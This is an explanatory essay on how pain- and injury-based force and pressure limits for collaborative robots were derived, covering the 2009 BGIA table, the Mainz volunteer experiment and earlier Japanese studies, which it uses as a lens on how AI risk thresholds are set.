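# Pain-Based Force Limits for Collaborative Robots and What They Teach About Setting AI Risk Thresholds

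## What a harm threshold is, for robots and for AI

A harm threshold is a limit set in advance on something that can hurt people, such as driving speed, radiation dose or workshop noise. People may carry on while they are below the limit, but must stop or make the situation safer if they exceed it.

In 2009 German safety bodies published limits of this kind for industrial robots that work beside people, specifying how hard a machine may press on or strike each region of the body. Since 2023 AI companies and governments have begun to set thresholds for the most capable AI models, covering harms such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. The robot limits are worth studying because the record of how they were set is unusually complete. Some of the numbers in the standard can be traced back to tests in which volunteers pressed a button when they began to feel pain. AI thresholds have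 a shorter history and less evidence behind them.

### Working beside a robot without a fence

An industrial robot is, roughly, a programmable arm that moves tools or parts around a factory. Factories traditionally fenced robots off and kept people out while they ran. *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, says that this separation often rules out using a robot for jobs that need human intervention. Fencing therefore keeps a factory from combining people's skill at imprecise tasks with robots' skill at repetitive ones.

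A *collaborative robot*, or cobot, is an industrial robot in a task where it shares space with people and may touch them. Fences between robots and people cost money and take up floor space, as *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* points out. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report funded by German accident insurers, lists the insurers' own reasons for wanting fences removed: better ergonomics, better inclusion of workers with special needs, and less temptation to bypass safety guards.

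The term "collaborative robot" is slightly misleading. A weak, slow, well-padded arm is still dangerous if it is holding a knife, an example that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots gives in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. For this reason, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard, drops the term and uses only "collaborative application". Most other people still say "cobot", which is fine as long as they remember that the gripper, the workpiece and the task matter as much as the arm.

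A robot can run without a fence if it stops when a person comes near, keeps its distance by monitoring speed and separation, or moves only while a person guides it by hand. Another mode, *power and force limiting*, allows unplanned contact with a moving robot, provided that force and pressure stay under set limits. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, describes how engineers achieve this. Force or torque sensors detect contact, monitored speed limits make sure the arm can stop in time, and position limits keep it away from the head and neck. Padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers soften any contact.

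A robot takes time to stop after it touches someone. BGIA's *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (2009) describes a collision with an upper arm. The robot slows down before it reaches the arm. It touches the arm and begins to dent the flesh, but its sensors register a collision only once the force has passed a preset value. Then it brakes, still pressing deeper, until its speed reaches zero and it backs away. The limit applies to the whole collision, including the time after the sensors register it. To check a finished installation, engineers fix a measuring device with a spring and some padding where a hand or arm might be, and let the robot run into it. If either the force or the pressure is too high, the installation fails.

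The limits are meant for exceptional contact, such as when somebody reaches for a falling part, and not for contact as a normal part of the job. BGIA classes collisions as undesired events, and DGUV wants contact kept to a minimum.

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned many of the experiments. Its research institute, IFA (formerly BGIA), drew up the first medical and biomechanical requirements for workplaces with cobots. ISO's robot committee, ISO/TC 299, writes the international standards that now contain the limits.

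### Clamping, impact, and why one number is not enough

A robot can hurt someone by squeezing or hitting them. In a *clamping contact*, the robot traps a body part between its own moving part and something else, such as a table edge. In an *impact contact*, the body part is free to recoil. Standards call these *quasi-static contact* and *transient contact* respectively, and ISO bases its definitions on this same difference. Nelson Shea describes the first as "like clamping" and the second as "a bump or knock".

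In a plot of force against time, clamping force builds slowly and then stays constant once the robot has stopped, while impact force rises sharply and drops again. Earlier experiments reviewed by Behrens and Pliske suggest that people can take considerably more force from a brief impact than from slow clamping before it hurts, so the two need separate limits. When an impact ends with the hand pinned, the force spikes and then levels off, and BGIA applies both limits.

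Each kind of contact needs a limit on force and another on pressure. Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N). A one-kilogram bag of sugar weighs about 10 N. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, measured here in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²).

Suppose someone pushes the lid of a jam jar against your forearm with a force of 40 N. The lid has an area of about 40 cm², so the pressure is about 1 N/cm², and you would feel a firm push. If they pushed just as hard with the capped end of a marker pen, which has an area of about 1 cm², the pressure would be about 40 N/cm², and you would probably want them to stop. Because the force is the same in both cases, a limit on force alone would either allow both pushes or rule out both.

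A limit on pressure alone also fails, because it allows too much force over a large area. If 40 N/cm² were the only rule, the jar lid could push with 1,600 N, the weight of about 160 kg, and still comply. A large soft surface can overload a person's deeper tissue, or knock them over, at a pressure they barely feel on their skin.

So the two limits work together. If $\hat{p}$ is the pressure limit, $\hat{F}$ the force limit and $A$ the contact area, then (assuming that the pressure spreads evenly) the largest force the robot may apply is

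$$F_{\max}(A) = \min(\hat{p}A,\ \hat{F}).$$

BGIA illustrates this for a hand, with assumed limits of 50 N/cm² and 135 N. At a contact area of 1 cm² the robot may push with 50 N, and at 2 cm² with 100 N. The two limits meet at 2.7 cm² (135 ÷ 50). Above that area the force limit applies, so even a 10 cm² pad may push with only 135 N. In practice, edges and corners concentrate pressure, so engineers measure both force and pressure instead of calculating one from the other.

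### Pain, injury and percentiles

A limit needs an *endpoint*, the effect on people that it is meant to prevent. For a cobot, the endpoint might be pain, a bruise or a broken bone, while for a dam it is usually death.

*Pain onset*, also called the pressure pain threshold, is the point at which rising pressure first feels slightly painful. An experimenter slowly increases the load until the volunteer signals that the pressure has become painful, so the threshold is a person's report rather than a property of the skin. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* notes that it differs between people and for the same person at different times. *Injury onset* is the lowest load that leaves a visible mark, such as a bruise or swelling. Cobot safety work has used both endpoints. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that the choice between them depends on the collision risk found when a particular workplace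 is assessed.

Because people differ, an experiment on pain onset produces a spread of values, and whoever sets the limit has to choose a single one, usually a *percentile*. The 75th percentile, or third quartile, is the value at or below which three quarters of the measurements lie.

Take ten invented people. A rod presses each one's forearm until it first hurts slightly. In order, the pressures in N/cm² are:

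110, 130, 140, 150, 160, 170, 190, 210, 240, 300.

With ten values, the 75th percentile falls between the seventh and the eighth, so we can use 200, though statistical conventions differ slightly on where in that gap to put it. If a robot pressed all ten people at exactly that limit, seven would feel pain. The most sensitive would start to feel it at 110, little more than half the limit. The other three would feel only pressure.

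A limit at the 75th percentile protects about a quarter of people from pain, not three quarters as the name might suggest. People are protected only if the limit is below their pain threshold, so a higher percentile protects fewer of them. Door heights work the other way, since a door as tall as the 95th percentile of human height lets 95% of people through without ducking. At the 25th percentile, the limit for the same ten people would be about 135, and two of them would have felt pain on reaching it.

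The pressure limits that DGUV published in 2017 came from an experiment on 100 volunteers in Mainz. They are set at the third quartile of pain-onset thresholds, so at the limit about three quarters of people like those volunteers would already feel some pain. This is the first slight pain, far below the most that people can bear, and a robot that stays well below its limit will hurt fewer people than one that operates right at it.

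### Three kinds of threshold for AI

For AI the word "threshold" covers several quite different things. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort them by what they measure. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models.)

A *compute threshold* is a limit on the computation used to train a model, above which duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Developers can measure training compute fairly easily and forecast it early in development, but it is only an indirect indicator of harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and catch large ones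 that are benign. Both works therefore treat it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A *capability threshold* is a described ability that triggers safeguards or a halt if a model has it. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The developer must test what the model can do, which is harder than counting operations but closer to what people are worried about. Companies mostly use this kind of threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers either announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts or could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

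A *risk threshold* is a stated maximum for the likelihood and severity of harm. A hypothetical threshold for AI might forbid releasing a model that would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Other industries have real thresholds. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

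A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well prepared everyone else is. Two equally capable models can pose different risks if anyone can download and modify one while the other is available only through a monitored service. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three but the hardest to apply, because estimates of risk from AI are still so unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

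Training compute is roughly like the size of the robot's motor, capability is like the force its arm can exert, and risk is like the chance that somebody on the shift gets hurt, and how badly.

Many capability thresholds are based on *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 30 out of another 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift can be described as ten percentage points or as a 50% increase in successes. Both are correct, but they give different impressions. Uplift also depends on the comparison group, since 25 novices might have succeeded with a good textbook and no AI. Estimates of the risk a model adds have the same problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers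 use different baselines.

AI developers and legislators both set AI risk thresholds. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own safety frameworks, which define capability thresholds and the measures to take when a model reaches them. Legislators, chiefly in the European Union, California and New York, decide which models and harms bring legal duties.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. One example it reproduces is Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which applies when a model provides "sufficient uplift". A well-run trial could measure the uplift, but it is less clear what evidence would establish how much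 is sufficient.

The robot limits raise the same difficulty in a form that is easier to work through. Someone has to choose to measure pain rather than bruising. An experimenter can then find the pressure at which each of 100 people first feels pain, but someone still has to turn those 100 readings into one figure in a table. Which parts of a threshold can we settle by measurement, and which require a decision about how much harm is acceptable?

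## The 2009 German limits, drawn from a literature survey

In the late 2000s ISO revised its safety standards for industrial robots to allow for machines that work beside people, but the new text set no limits on how hard such a machine could hit someone. A company installing one still had to assess the risk of injury, with nothing to compare its measurements against. According to IFA's *Occupational safety at workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010), an expert committee of the German accident insurers launched a research project to supply the missing figures. IFA, then called BGIA, published the result in October 2009 and revised it in February 2011. These BG/BGIA recommendations (BG stands for *Berufsgenossenschaft*, a German accident insurance institution) contain the first full table of limits on contact between robots and people.

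BGIA attached conditions to the table of limits. It bans sharp edges and rough surfaces wherever a robot might touch someone, requires contact surfaces at least 5 mm across, and wants companies to mark possible collision areas in black and yellow. The limits do not cover people who misuse the robot or provoke a collision on purpose.

### Fifteen body regions and three limits

BGIA divides the body into four main regions (head and neck, trunk, arms, legs) and splits these into 15 smaller ones, so that every point on the skin belongs to a region. The division is deliberately crude because people planning a workplace have to be able to decide quickly which regions a robot could hit, as Ottersbach and Huelke explain in *Requirements for hazard analyses referring to mechanical exposure in workplace applications*.

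Each region has a limit for clamping force, one for impact force and one for pressure. A fourth figure, the stiffness, is the force needed to dent that part of the body by one millimetre. Eight of the 15 rows are:

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 175 | 30 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 90 | 20 | 75 |
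| Front of neck, larynx | 35 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Chest | 140 | 210 | 45 | 25 |
| Belly | 110 | 160 | 35 | 10 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190 | 50 | 30 |
| Hand and fingers | 135 | 180 | 60 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 250 | 80 | 50 |

The limits allow a robot to clamp a thigh more than three times as hard as a face. The force limit for the larynx is 35 N, about the weight of 3.5 kg, for both clamping and impact. In every other region, the impact limit is 14% (thigh) to 50% (chest) higher than the clamping limit. Each region has a single pressure limit for both kinds of contact.

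All the figures in the table, including those in the rows left out here, are multiples of five. Four regions (back and shoulders, pelvis, buttocks, thigh and knee) share the highest impact limit, 250 N. Raw measurements are rarely this tidy, so the figures are probably rounded judgements.

The stiffness figures matter because a robot needs some distance in which to stop. BGIA treats flesh as a spring, so if $\hat{F}$ is the force limit and $k$ the stiffness, the robot can press in by

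$$x = \frac{\hat{F}}{k}$$

before it reaches the limit. For clamping, that is 11 mm at the belly (110 ÷ 10) but only 0.87 mm at the forehead (130 ÷ 150). The forehead has the higher force limit, yet the robot has less than a tenth of the distance in which to stop. The energy that goes into the dent is $\hat{F}^2/2k$, or about 0.6 joules for the belly and 0.06 for the forehead. (Lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule.) Real tissue is not a perfect spring, and BGIA offers this only as a first approximation.

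### An injury limit, not a pain limit

The endpoint came from the accident insurer for the metalworking industry in northern and southern Germany, according to *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010), an article in KANBrief, the magazine of Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. A collision may strain the skin and the tissue under it but must not cause a bleeding wound, break a bone or otherwise damage the skeleton. BGIA adds that no injury may exceed category 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

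Doctors and crash researchers use that scale to grade individual injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). Category 1 includes bruises, shallow cuts and some small fractures, such as a broken finger, so the separate ban on fractures rules out injuries that a limit based on category 1 alone would allow.

This definition does not consider pain, and a robot that kept to every limit could still hurt and bruise someone. BGIA accepts that a collision might interrupt the person's work, or even require professional treatment, and tells employers to check afterwards whether the person is fit to carry on. It also assumes that the person was healthy beforehand, so a company doctor has to clear people for work with a cobot. The eyes and other sense organs need separate protection, such as goggles.

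The insurer had to write its own definition because existing practice had none. Machine safety used two categories, S1 for reversible injuries and S2 for irreversible injuries or death. S1 doesn't help in deciding how hard a robot may bump someone, since a red mark and a deep bruise both heal. The engineering institute Fraunhofer IFF later studied the question for the same commission and reported in *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* that it found no clear definition of a tolerable load for occupational safety. A literature survey can help estimate what force causes a bruise, but the insurer had to decide for itself that bruises are acceptable and bleeding wounds are not.

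### From the table to a workbench

In BGIA's example for the hand, the pressure limit is stricter for contact areas up to 2.7 cm²; above that, the force limit is. A companion diagram shows that the highest average pressure allowed stays at 50 N/cm² up to 2.7 cm², then falls to 27 N/cm² at 5 cm² and 13.5 N/cm² at 10 cm². The example assumes a pressure limit of 50 N/cm², but the table allows 60 N/cm² for the hand. At 60 N/cm², the force limit takes over at 2.25 cm² (135 N ÷ 60 N/cm²), the area of a disc about 17 mm across.

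BGIA also works through an imaginary assembly job. A worker reaches through a window in a partition and holds cables out of the way while a robot plugs components into a console. The worker's hands and arms come within 8 cm of the moving robot. Over 100 trial runs, the force the robot measures during normal work varies by up to 8 N either way, so engineers program the robot to treat any larger deviation as a collision and back away.

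Because the robot reverses at once, BGIA expects impacts but no clamping. The robot could hit the upper arm, the forearm or the hand, so BGIA uses the strictest limits for these regions: an impact force of 180 N (from the hand) and a pressure of 50 N/cm² (from the arm). It also uses the highest stiffness of the three, 75 N/mm for the hand.

By these figures, the robot can press in by at most 2.4 mm (180 ÷ 75) before it has to move away. An arm travelling at 250 mm per second would cover that distance in about a hundredth of a second, so it has to move slowly, brake quickly, or both. The contact surface has to be at least 3.6 cm² (180 ÷ 50), the area of a disc about 21 mm across. The example gripper's jaws have a contact area of 4.8 cm², so 180 N spread evenly over them would be 37.5 N/cm², which is below the limit of 50 N/cm².

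Real contact is rarely that even, so BGIA wanted companies to measure the peak pressure. Because no standard instrument could yet do this adequately, BGIA let them estimate the pressure for the time being from the measured force and an imprint of the contact area.

### Where the numbers came from

According to IFA, its researchers based the table on medical studies and documented injuries, along with the mechanical loads that had caused them. They also used existing German safety limits for automatic doors, gates and shutters, and made some preliminary measurements to check the quality of the data. The comparison with doors makes sense for clamping, since a closing gate can trap an arm much as a robot can. It is less clear how far the comparison helps with a narrow gripper, or with differences between body parts such as the face and the thigh.

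To derive limits from the injury data, the institute and the expert committee "laid down certain parameters". IFA does not explain what these were, and the recommendations do not link each figure to a study, so a reader cannot tell why the clamping limit for the face is 65 N and not 55 or 80. Ottersbach and Umbreit write in *Research on Biomechanic Stress Factors of Workplaces with Collaborating Robots* that robot manufacturers and users also helped develop the content. That probably made the document more practical, but it makes it harder to tell which figures came from evidence and which from discussion.

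Sources differ on how well the institute had tested the limits. KANBrief describes them as "validated by various random tests in the laboratory", while Ottersbach and Umbreit call them selectively verified. Ottersbach and Huelke, both from the institute, wrote that validation would take years of further research with medical universities. Their account is more plausible, because spot checks might catch a badly wrong limit but cannot establish 45 separate limits (three for each of 15 body regions).

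BGIA calls the figures "orientation values" and warns that future research might change them. *Druckschmerzschwellen bei Druckreizen* (Rodday, Geißler and colleagues, 2011), a paper from the University of Mainz and IFA, describes the limits as temporary and says that the institute set them from some literature data and from rules for other hazards.

Little better evidence was available. Muttray, Geißler and Letzel (2012), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, an article for company doctors, report that there was very little medical knowledge about injuries from collisions with cobots. This is unsurprising because factories had spent decades keeping people away from robots.

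### What the Mainz reviewers could not find

The accident insurers next paid the university medical centre in Mainz to search the literature more thoroughly. The searches produced seven reports, according to DGUV. They covered published pain thresholds, vulnerable structures in the body, illnesses and medicines that make people easier to injure, and the gap between the onset of pain and that of tissue damage.

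The main result of the 2010 review was that it found no systematic, standardised measurements of pain onset across the human body. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) describe this result in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, the final report on the experiment that followed.

Many researchers had measured pain onset, but their results were not directly comparable. Rodday and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed and found that thresholds varied considerably with the method, the body region, the size of the probe and how fast the pressure rose. In most of the studies, the experimenter pressed a handheld gauge, called an algometer, against the skin. If one laboratory reported 40 N for the forearm and another reported 60 N for the thigh, the thigh might be less sensitive, or the second laboratory might have used a wider probe. A table compiled from such results would mix differences between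 body parts with differences between laboratories' measurement methods.

Researchers had also barely studied the effects of age, body fat, muscle condition or local pressure peaks, though they had found that women generally had clearly lower thresholds than men. Muttray and colleagues point out that nearly all the studies of "pressure pain thresholds" had measured force rather than pressure, which makes them little help in setting a pressure limit.

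It was also unclear whether a limit based on pain would prevent injury. If people always feel pain before they bruise, a limit at pain onset will also prevent bruises. DGUV takes pain onset to lie close to the onset of injury in general, but Muttray and colleagues knew of only a few studies on whether pressing until pain begins leaves marks on the skin, and all of those studies had flawed methods.

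Some researchers had instead measured pain tolerance, the most pain a person will put up with. Rodday and colleagues consider such experiments ethically and medically questionable. In one, experimenters pushed volunteers' chests in by 4 cm.

The 2009 limits were meant to prevent injury, and the review's main gap concerned pain, so none of this showed that the limits were wrong. But because of that gap, anyone who wanted limits based on pain would have to measure it themselves, as the Mainz team later did with 100 volunteers.

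### What publishing provisional numbers made possible

The insurers published the limits in 2009 rather than wait for better data, which gave companies something to design and test against. Ottersbach and Huelke report that the institute was soon using the recommendations to advise robot manufacturers, factories and standards groups. It also passed the limits to the people drafting ISO/TS 15066, ISO's technical specification on cobots.

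Because the draft gave numbers, including stiffness values for body regions, rather than only telling companies to avoid injury, people outside Germany could examine it. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Falco, Marvel and Norcross built a prototype device, described in *Collaborative Robotics* (2012), that reproduces the stiffness of different body regions and measures the force when a robot runs into it. They used it both to test robots and to evaluate the proposed limits.

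Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded a study of the draft by its Human Science Group in Buxton. The resulting report, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (2012), examines the evidence for the force limits, the methods for testing them, and whether the overall approach was likely to protect people adequately. Even with the right limits, a robot can injure someone if a sensor fails or a worker behaves unexpectedly, so the group also considered equipment failure rates and human reliability, as well as whether protective equipment would help in a collision.

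Because the 2009 limits were specific numbers, later researchers could also correct them. DGUV planned its map of pain thresholds partly to validate the limits and adapt them if necessary.

The drawback is that provisional numbers can stay in use for a long time. Companies design workplaces around them, engineers build test equipment to match, and the next committee starts with a draft that already includes them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, name the BG/BGIA recommendations as one of two sources for the limits that ISO published in 2016 and carried over unchanged into its 2025 standard.

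## The Mainz experiment: pressing 100 volunteers until it hurt

The literature review had found no comparable measurements of pain onset across the body, so DGUV paid the Mainz medical centre to make some. Between 2011 and 2014 researchers pressed the same kind of plunger against 29 points on 100 volunteers and recorded the force at which each person first felt pain. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* lists its own institute IFA and the university's institutes for occupational medicine and medical statistics as the institutions behind project FP-0317.

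### Earlier tests in Japan

Japanese researchers had pressed volunteers for the same purpose in the 1990s. In *Evaluation of Human Pain Tolerance for Human-Oriented Robot Design*, Ikeda and Sugimoto (1998) describe tests they ran with colleagues from Toyota and the Toyota Technological Institute. A pneumatic cylinder pushed a brass disc 10 mm wide against 12 points on 16 people, who hit a stop switch when they reached their pain tolerance, not when the pain began. The average force at tolerance ranged from 65 N to 146 N across the points, and the lowest single reading at each point ranged from 13 N to 46 N.

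Ikeda and Sugimoto chose pain partly because they thought it was a stable sensation that varies little between people. Their results don't support this very well. At every point, the highest reading was at least 133 N, and it was nearly three times the lowest or more. They also gave 13 men increasingly hard taps, and suggested that for contacts much shorter than a tenth of a second, the limit depends on force multiplied by duration, so people can accept twice the force for half the time.

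Engineers soon designed robots around such limits. *Evaluation of Human Pain Tolerance and Its Application* describes a soft covering and an emergency stop that together kept collision forces below the tolerance limit.

*Measurement of Human Pain Tolerance to Mechanical Stimulus of Human-collaborative Robots* (Saito and Ikeda, 2005) lists several faults in the earlier measurements. The disc had moved at 13 mm per second, too fast to count as slow pressing, and nobody had checked how much probe shape or the volunteers' clothing mattered. Saito and Ikeda built a new machine that pressed at 1 or 2 mm per second. In trials, flat discs gave more scattered results than round-ended probes, probably because of their edges, so they used a round end.

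They tested nine healthy men and found the lowest average tolerance at the upper arm (112 N) and the highest at the back (294 N). They proposed a limit for robots of 57.7 N, the 5th percentile at the upper arm, which about 95% of similar men should be able to tolerate. This figure comes from a fitted bell curve, because nine men are too few to find a 5th percentile by counting.

The Mainz team stopped at the first slight pain, and tested enough people to see how widely they differ.

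### Choosing where to press

The Mainz researchers worked with IFA and with BGHM, the accident insurer for the wood and metal industries, to list body points that matter for safety at work. In July 2011 Axel Muttray, one of the researchers, presented the list to the German standards committee for robots, which includes manufacturers and users. The committee's experts discussed which points mattered in practice and changed the list. Companies that would later have to keep to the limits therefore had a say in where the researchers measured. Their input probably made the list more realistic and could hardly have biased the readings, but it also helped decide which parts of the body were not measured.

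The final 29 points leave out the eyes and the larynx, where pressing could injure someone, so the experiment could neither confirm nor correct BGIA's limits for the larynx. They also leave out the feet, because factory workers wear safety shoes, and the female breast, which is especially sensitive to pain. Men had one more point than women, on the chest muscle.

Some earlier studies had found lower pain thresholds on the non-dominant side of the body, so the team pressed that side wherever a point existed on both sides. As a check, they pressed four points on both hands. The pain threshold was only 2 or 3 N higher on the dominant side, on average.

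### How a measurement worked

A doctor first examined each volunteer, who then had ten practice presses to get used to the procedure. For the measurements, the volunteer sat or stood in a test rig, held still by supports such as vacuum mattresses. The square plunger was 14 mm across, with rounded edges and corners, and met the skin at a right angle.

At most points the force rose by 5 N per second. At the temple, jaw muscle and neck muscle it rose by only 2 N per second, because these places are more sensitive or easier to injure. The volunteer pressed a button when the pain began, and the plunger withdrew. At the fingertip, a typical press lasted about 12 seconds.

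A machine can keep the rise in force constant, which is difficult with a handheld gauge. A slow rise also reduces the error from reaction time. A half-second delay in pressing the button adds only 2.5 N to the reading, compared with 25 N if the force rose at 50 N per second.

Each volunteer went through all the points three times, usually over two days, for 87 presses in all (84 for women). After every press the volunteer rated the pain from 0 to 20, and an examiner checked the skin. Melia and colleagues had tried the method on ten people beforehand. Their paper, *Measuring mechanical pain* (2015), reports that the ratings showed people were following the instructions.

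### How much it took to hurt

The table gives results from the final report by Muttray and colleagues for nine of the 29 points. The peak pressure is the highest pressure anywhere under the plunger when pain begins.

| Body point | Force (N): 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Peak pressure (N/cm²): 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 9 | 15 | 26 | 34 | 66 | 182 |
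| Temple | 11 | 22 | 34 | 40 | 74 | 172 |
| Middle of forehead | 17 | 38 | 66 | 55 | 95 | 176 |
| Belly muscle | 14 | 27 | 47 | 40 | 84 | 335 |
| Shoulder muscle (deltoid) | 17 | 40 | 70 | 53 | 122 | 277 |
| Index fingertip, non-dominant hand | 35 | 58 | 102 | 84 | 185 | 341 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 26 | 44 | 69 | 74 | 141 | 279 |
| Thigh muscle | 23 | 52 | 110 | 67 | 125 | 404 |
| Calf muscle | 29 | 61 | 106 | 79 | 143 | 299 |

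Half the volunteers felt pain in the jaw muscle at 15 N or less, about the weight of a large bottle of water. The corresponding force for the fingertip was nearly four times as high. On average, pain thresholds on the legs were more than twice those on the head and neck.

Pain thresholds varied at least as much between people as between body parts. At the fingertip, the most sensitive volunteer signalled pain at 18 N and the least sensitive at 148 N.

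We can use these readings to check the 2009 limits, which BGIA intended to prevent injury rather than pain. BGIA allowed a robot to clamp the belly with up to 110 N, but all 100 volunteers felt pain there at 90 N or less. That force limit is for broad contact, though. With a plunger this small, a robot would reach BGIA's pressure limit of 35 N/cm² first.

The 35 N/cm² limit looks lax if it refers to average pressure but cautious if it refers to peak pressure, which is what BGIA wanted companies to measure. As an average over the plunger's 1.9 cm², it allows about 67 N, and some 95% of the volunteers would already have felt pain at that force. As a peak pressure, it is below the pain threshold of at least nine in ten volunteers. We need reliable peak pressures to judge how strict the limit is, but the researchers had to calculate part of the peak-pressure data.

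### The plunger's uncovered corners

The team first tried laying a loose pressure-sensitive film over a round plunger. The film wrinkled, and volunteers felt the creases as sharp points, which made their thresholds falsely low. The team therefore had a square plunger built with a different film glued onto it. This film had 184 sensor cells, each about 1 mm².

A square plunger has corners, and preliminary tests had shown that pressure rises mainly at the edges and corners. The researchers explicitly asked for sensors there, but this proved technically impossible. They had to estimate the pressure in the corners from the cells nearby, and did so separately for each press:

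1. Smooth the readings by averaging each cell with its neighbours. The cell's own reading counts for a quarter of the result.
2. Correct the cells on the rounded edge. A cell on a slope registers only part of the downward push, so multiply its reading by 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle of the slope. The factors for the three rows of cells are about 1.04, 1.44 and 3.88.
3. Extend the readings into each corner. Draw a straight line through three neighbouring cells and continue it to the middle of the corner. Do the same from the other side, and average the two values where they meet.
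4. Multiply each pressure by the area of its cell and add up the results, including the estimated cells in the corners. This gives the total force according to the film.
5. Compare this total with the force that the machine itself measured, which was accurate to about 2%. Multiply every pressure by whatever factor makes the two agree.
6. Take the highest pressure, whether it comes from a real cell or an estimated one.

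If $p_i$ is the pressure on cell $i$ after the corrections and estimates, $A_i$ the area of that cell and $F$ the force from the machine, the peak pressure is roughly

$$p_{\text{peak}} = \max_i(p_i) \times \frac{F}{\sum_i p_i A_i}.$$

Suppose the three cells next to a corner read 20, 30 and 40 N/cm². A straight line through them reaches 60 N/cm² two cells further on, in the middle of the corner. If the film's total is 20 N but the machine measured 40 N, every pressure doubles and the peak becomes 120 N/cm², although no sensor recorded even half of that. If the real pressure levelled off at 45 N/cm² inside the corner, doubling would give a peak closer to 90 N/cm². If it rose more steeply than a straight line, 120 N/cm² would be too low.

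When the film picked up only 5% of the force, the team had to rescale every pressure by a factor of 20. They judged peaks implausible when the film picked up less than 5%, and left those 310 of 8,420 measurements out when they compared groups of people or tested repeatability. A low share can also occur without any fault, when the corners really did carry most of the load.

The problem is worst on soft tissue. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, a later journal paper on the same experiment, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues report that over bone the peaks were more prominent and lay beneath the probe, while over muscle the pressure was highest around the corners. At the belly, the 90th percentile is about three times the 10th for force, but about eight times for peak pressure. Some of that extra spread may be real, but Muttray and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates add scatter.

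Two findings suggest that peak pressure still matters for pain. Some volunteers could point to where the pain came from, and the film showed the highest pressure there. Earlier research had also found that very small probes hurt at lower forces than larger ones.

Muttray and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.58 between the force at pain onset and the peak pressure. This is weaker evidence because step 5 multiplies every peak by the measured force, so force and peak pressure would tend to rise together anyway. Geissler and colleagues conclude only that peaks "could be relevant for pain onset". A laboratory in Magdeburg later disputed the pressure figures.

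Some companies redesigned sharp-edged tools to have rounded edges after hearing interim results, before the limits were settled. A rounded edge lowers the peak pressure whatever the correct limit is.

### Differences by sex, occupation and age

On average, women felt pain at about three quarters of the force that men did. The gap was widest at the shoulder muscle (27 N for women, 46 N for men) and narrowest at the back of the dominant hand (43 N and 47 N). The differences in peak pressure were less consistent.

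Metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers at nearly every point. At the shin, for example, they averaged 53 N and the others 42 N, after adjustment for sex. The difference at most points could be due to chance, but Muttray and colleagues take its consistent direction as a strong argument that it is real. They suggest that people who are very sensitive to pain may avoid metalwork, or that years of small knocks change how workers judge pain. Thresholds rose by about 4% per decade of age, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect.

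These differences affect any limit based on the whole group. Of the 100 volunteers, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers, and only 10 of the metalworkers were women. A sample with more women and more office staff would probably have had lower thresholds at every percentile, even with the same equipment.

### Would the same person give the same answer?

The team tested 20 volunteers again, usually a week later, with the same examiner, and another 20 with a different examiner. They summarised the agreement with a number called the intraclass correlation coefficient,

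$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ is the variance between people and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ the variance between repeated tests of the same person. A value of 1 means that all the spread comes from differences between people, while 0 means that it is all inconsistency.

For force, the coefficient averaged over all the body points was 0.92 with the same examiner and 0.95 with a different one. For peak pressure, the averages were 0.76 and 0.82, but with a different examiner the coefficient was only 0.24 at the forehead and 0.19 at the thigh. Geissler and colleagues advise caution with peak pressures at the spine, breastbone, forehead and belly.

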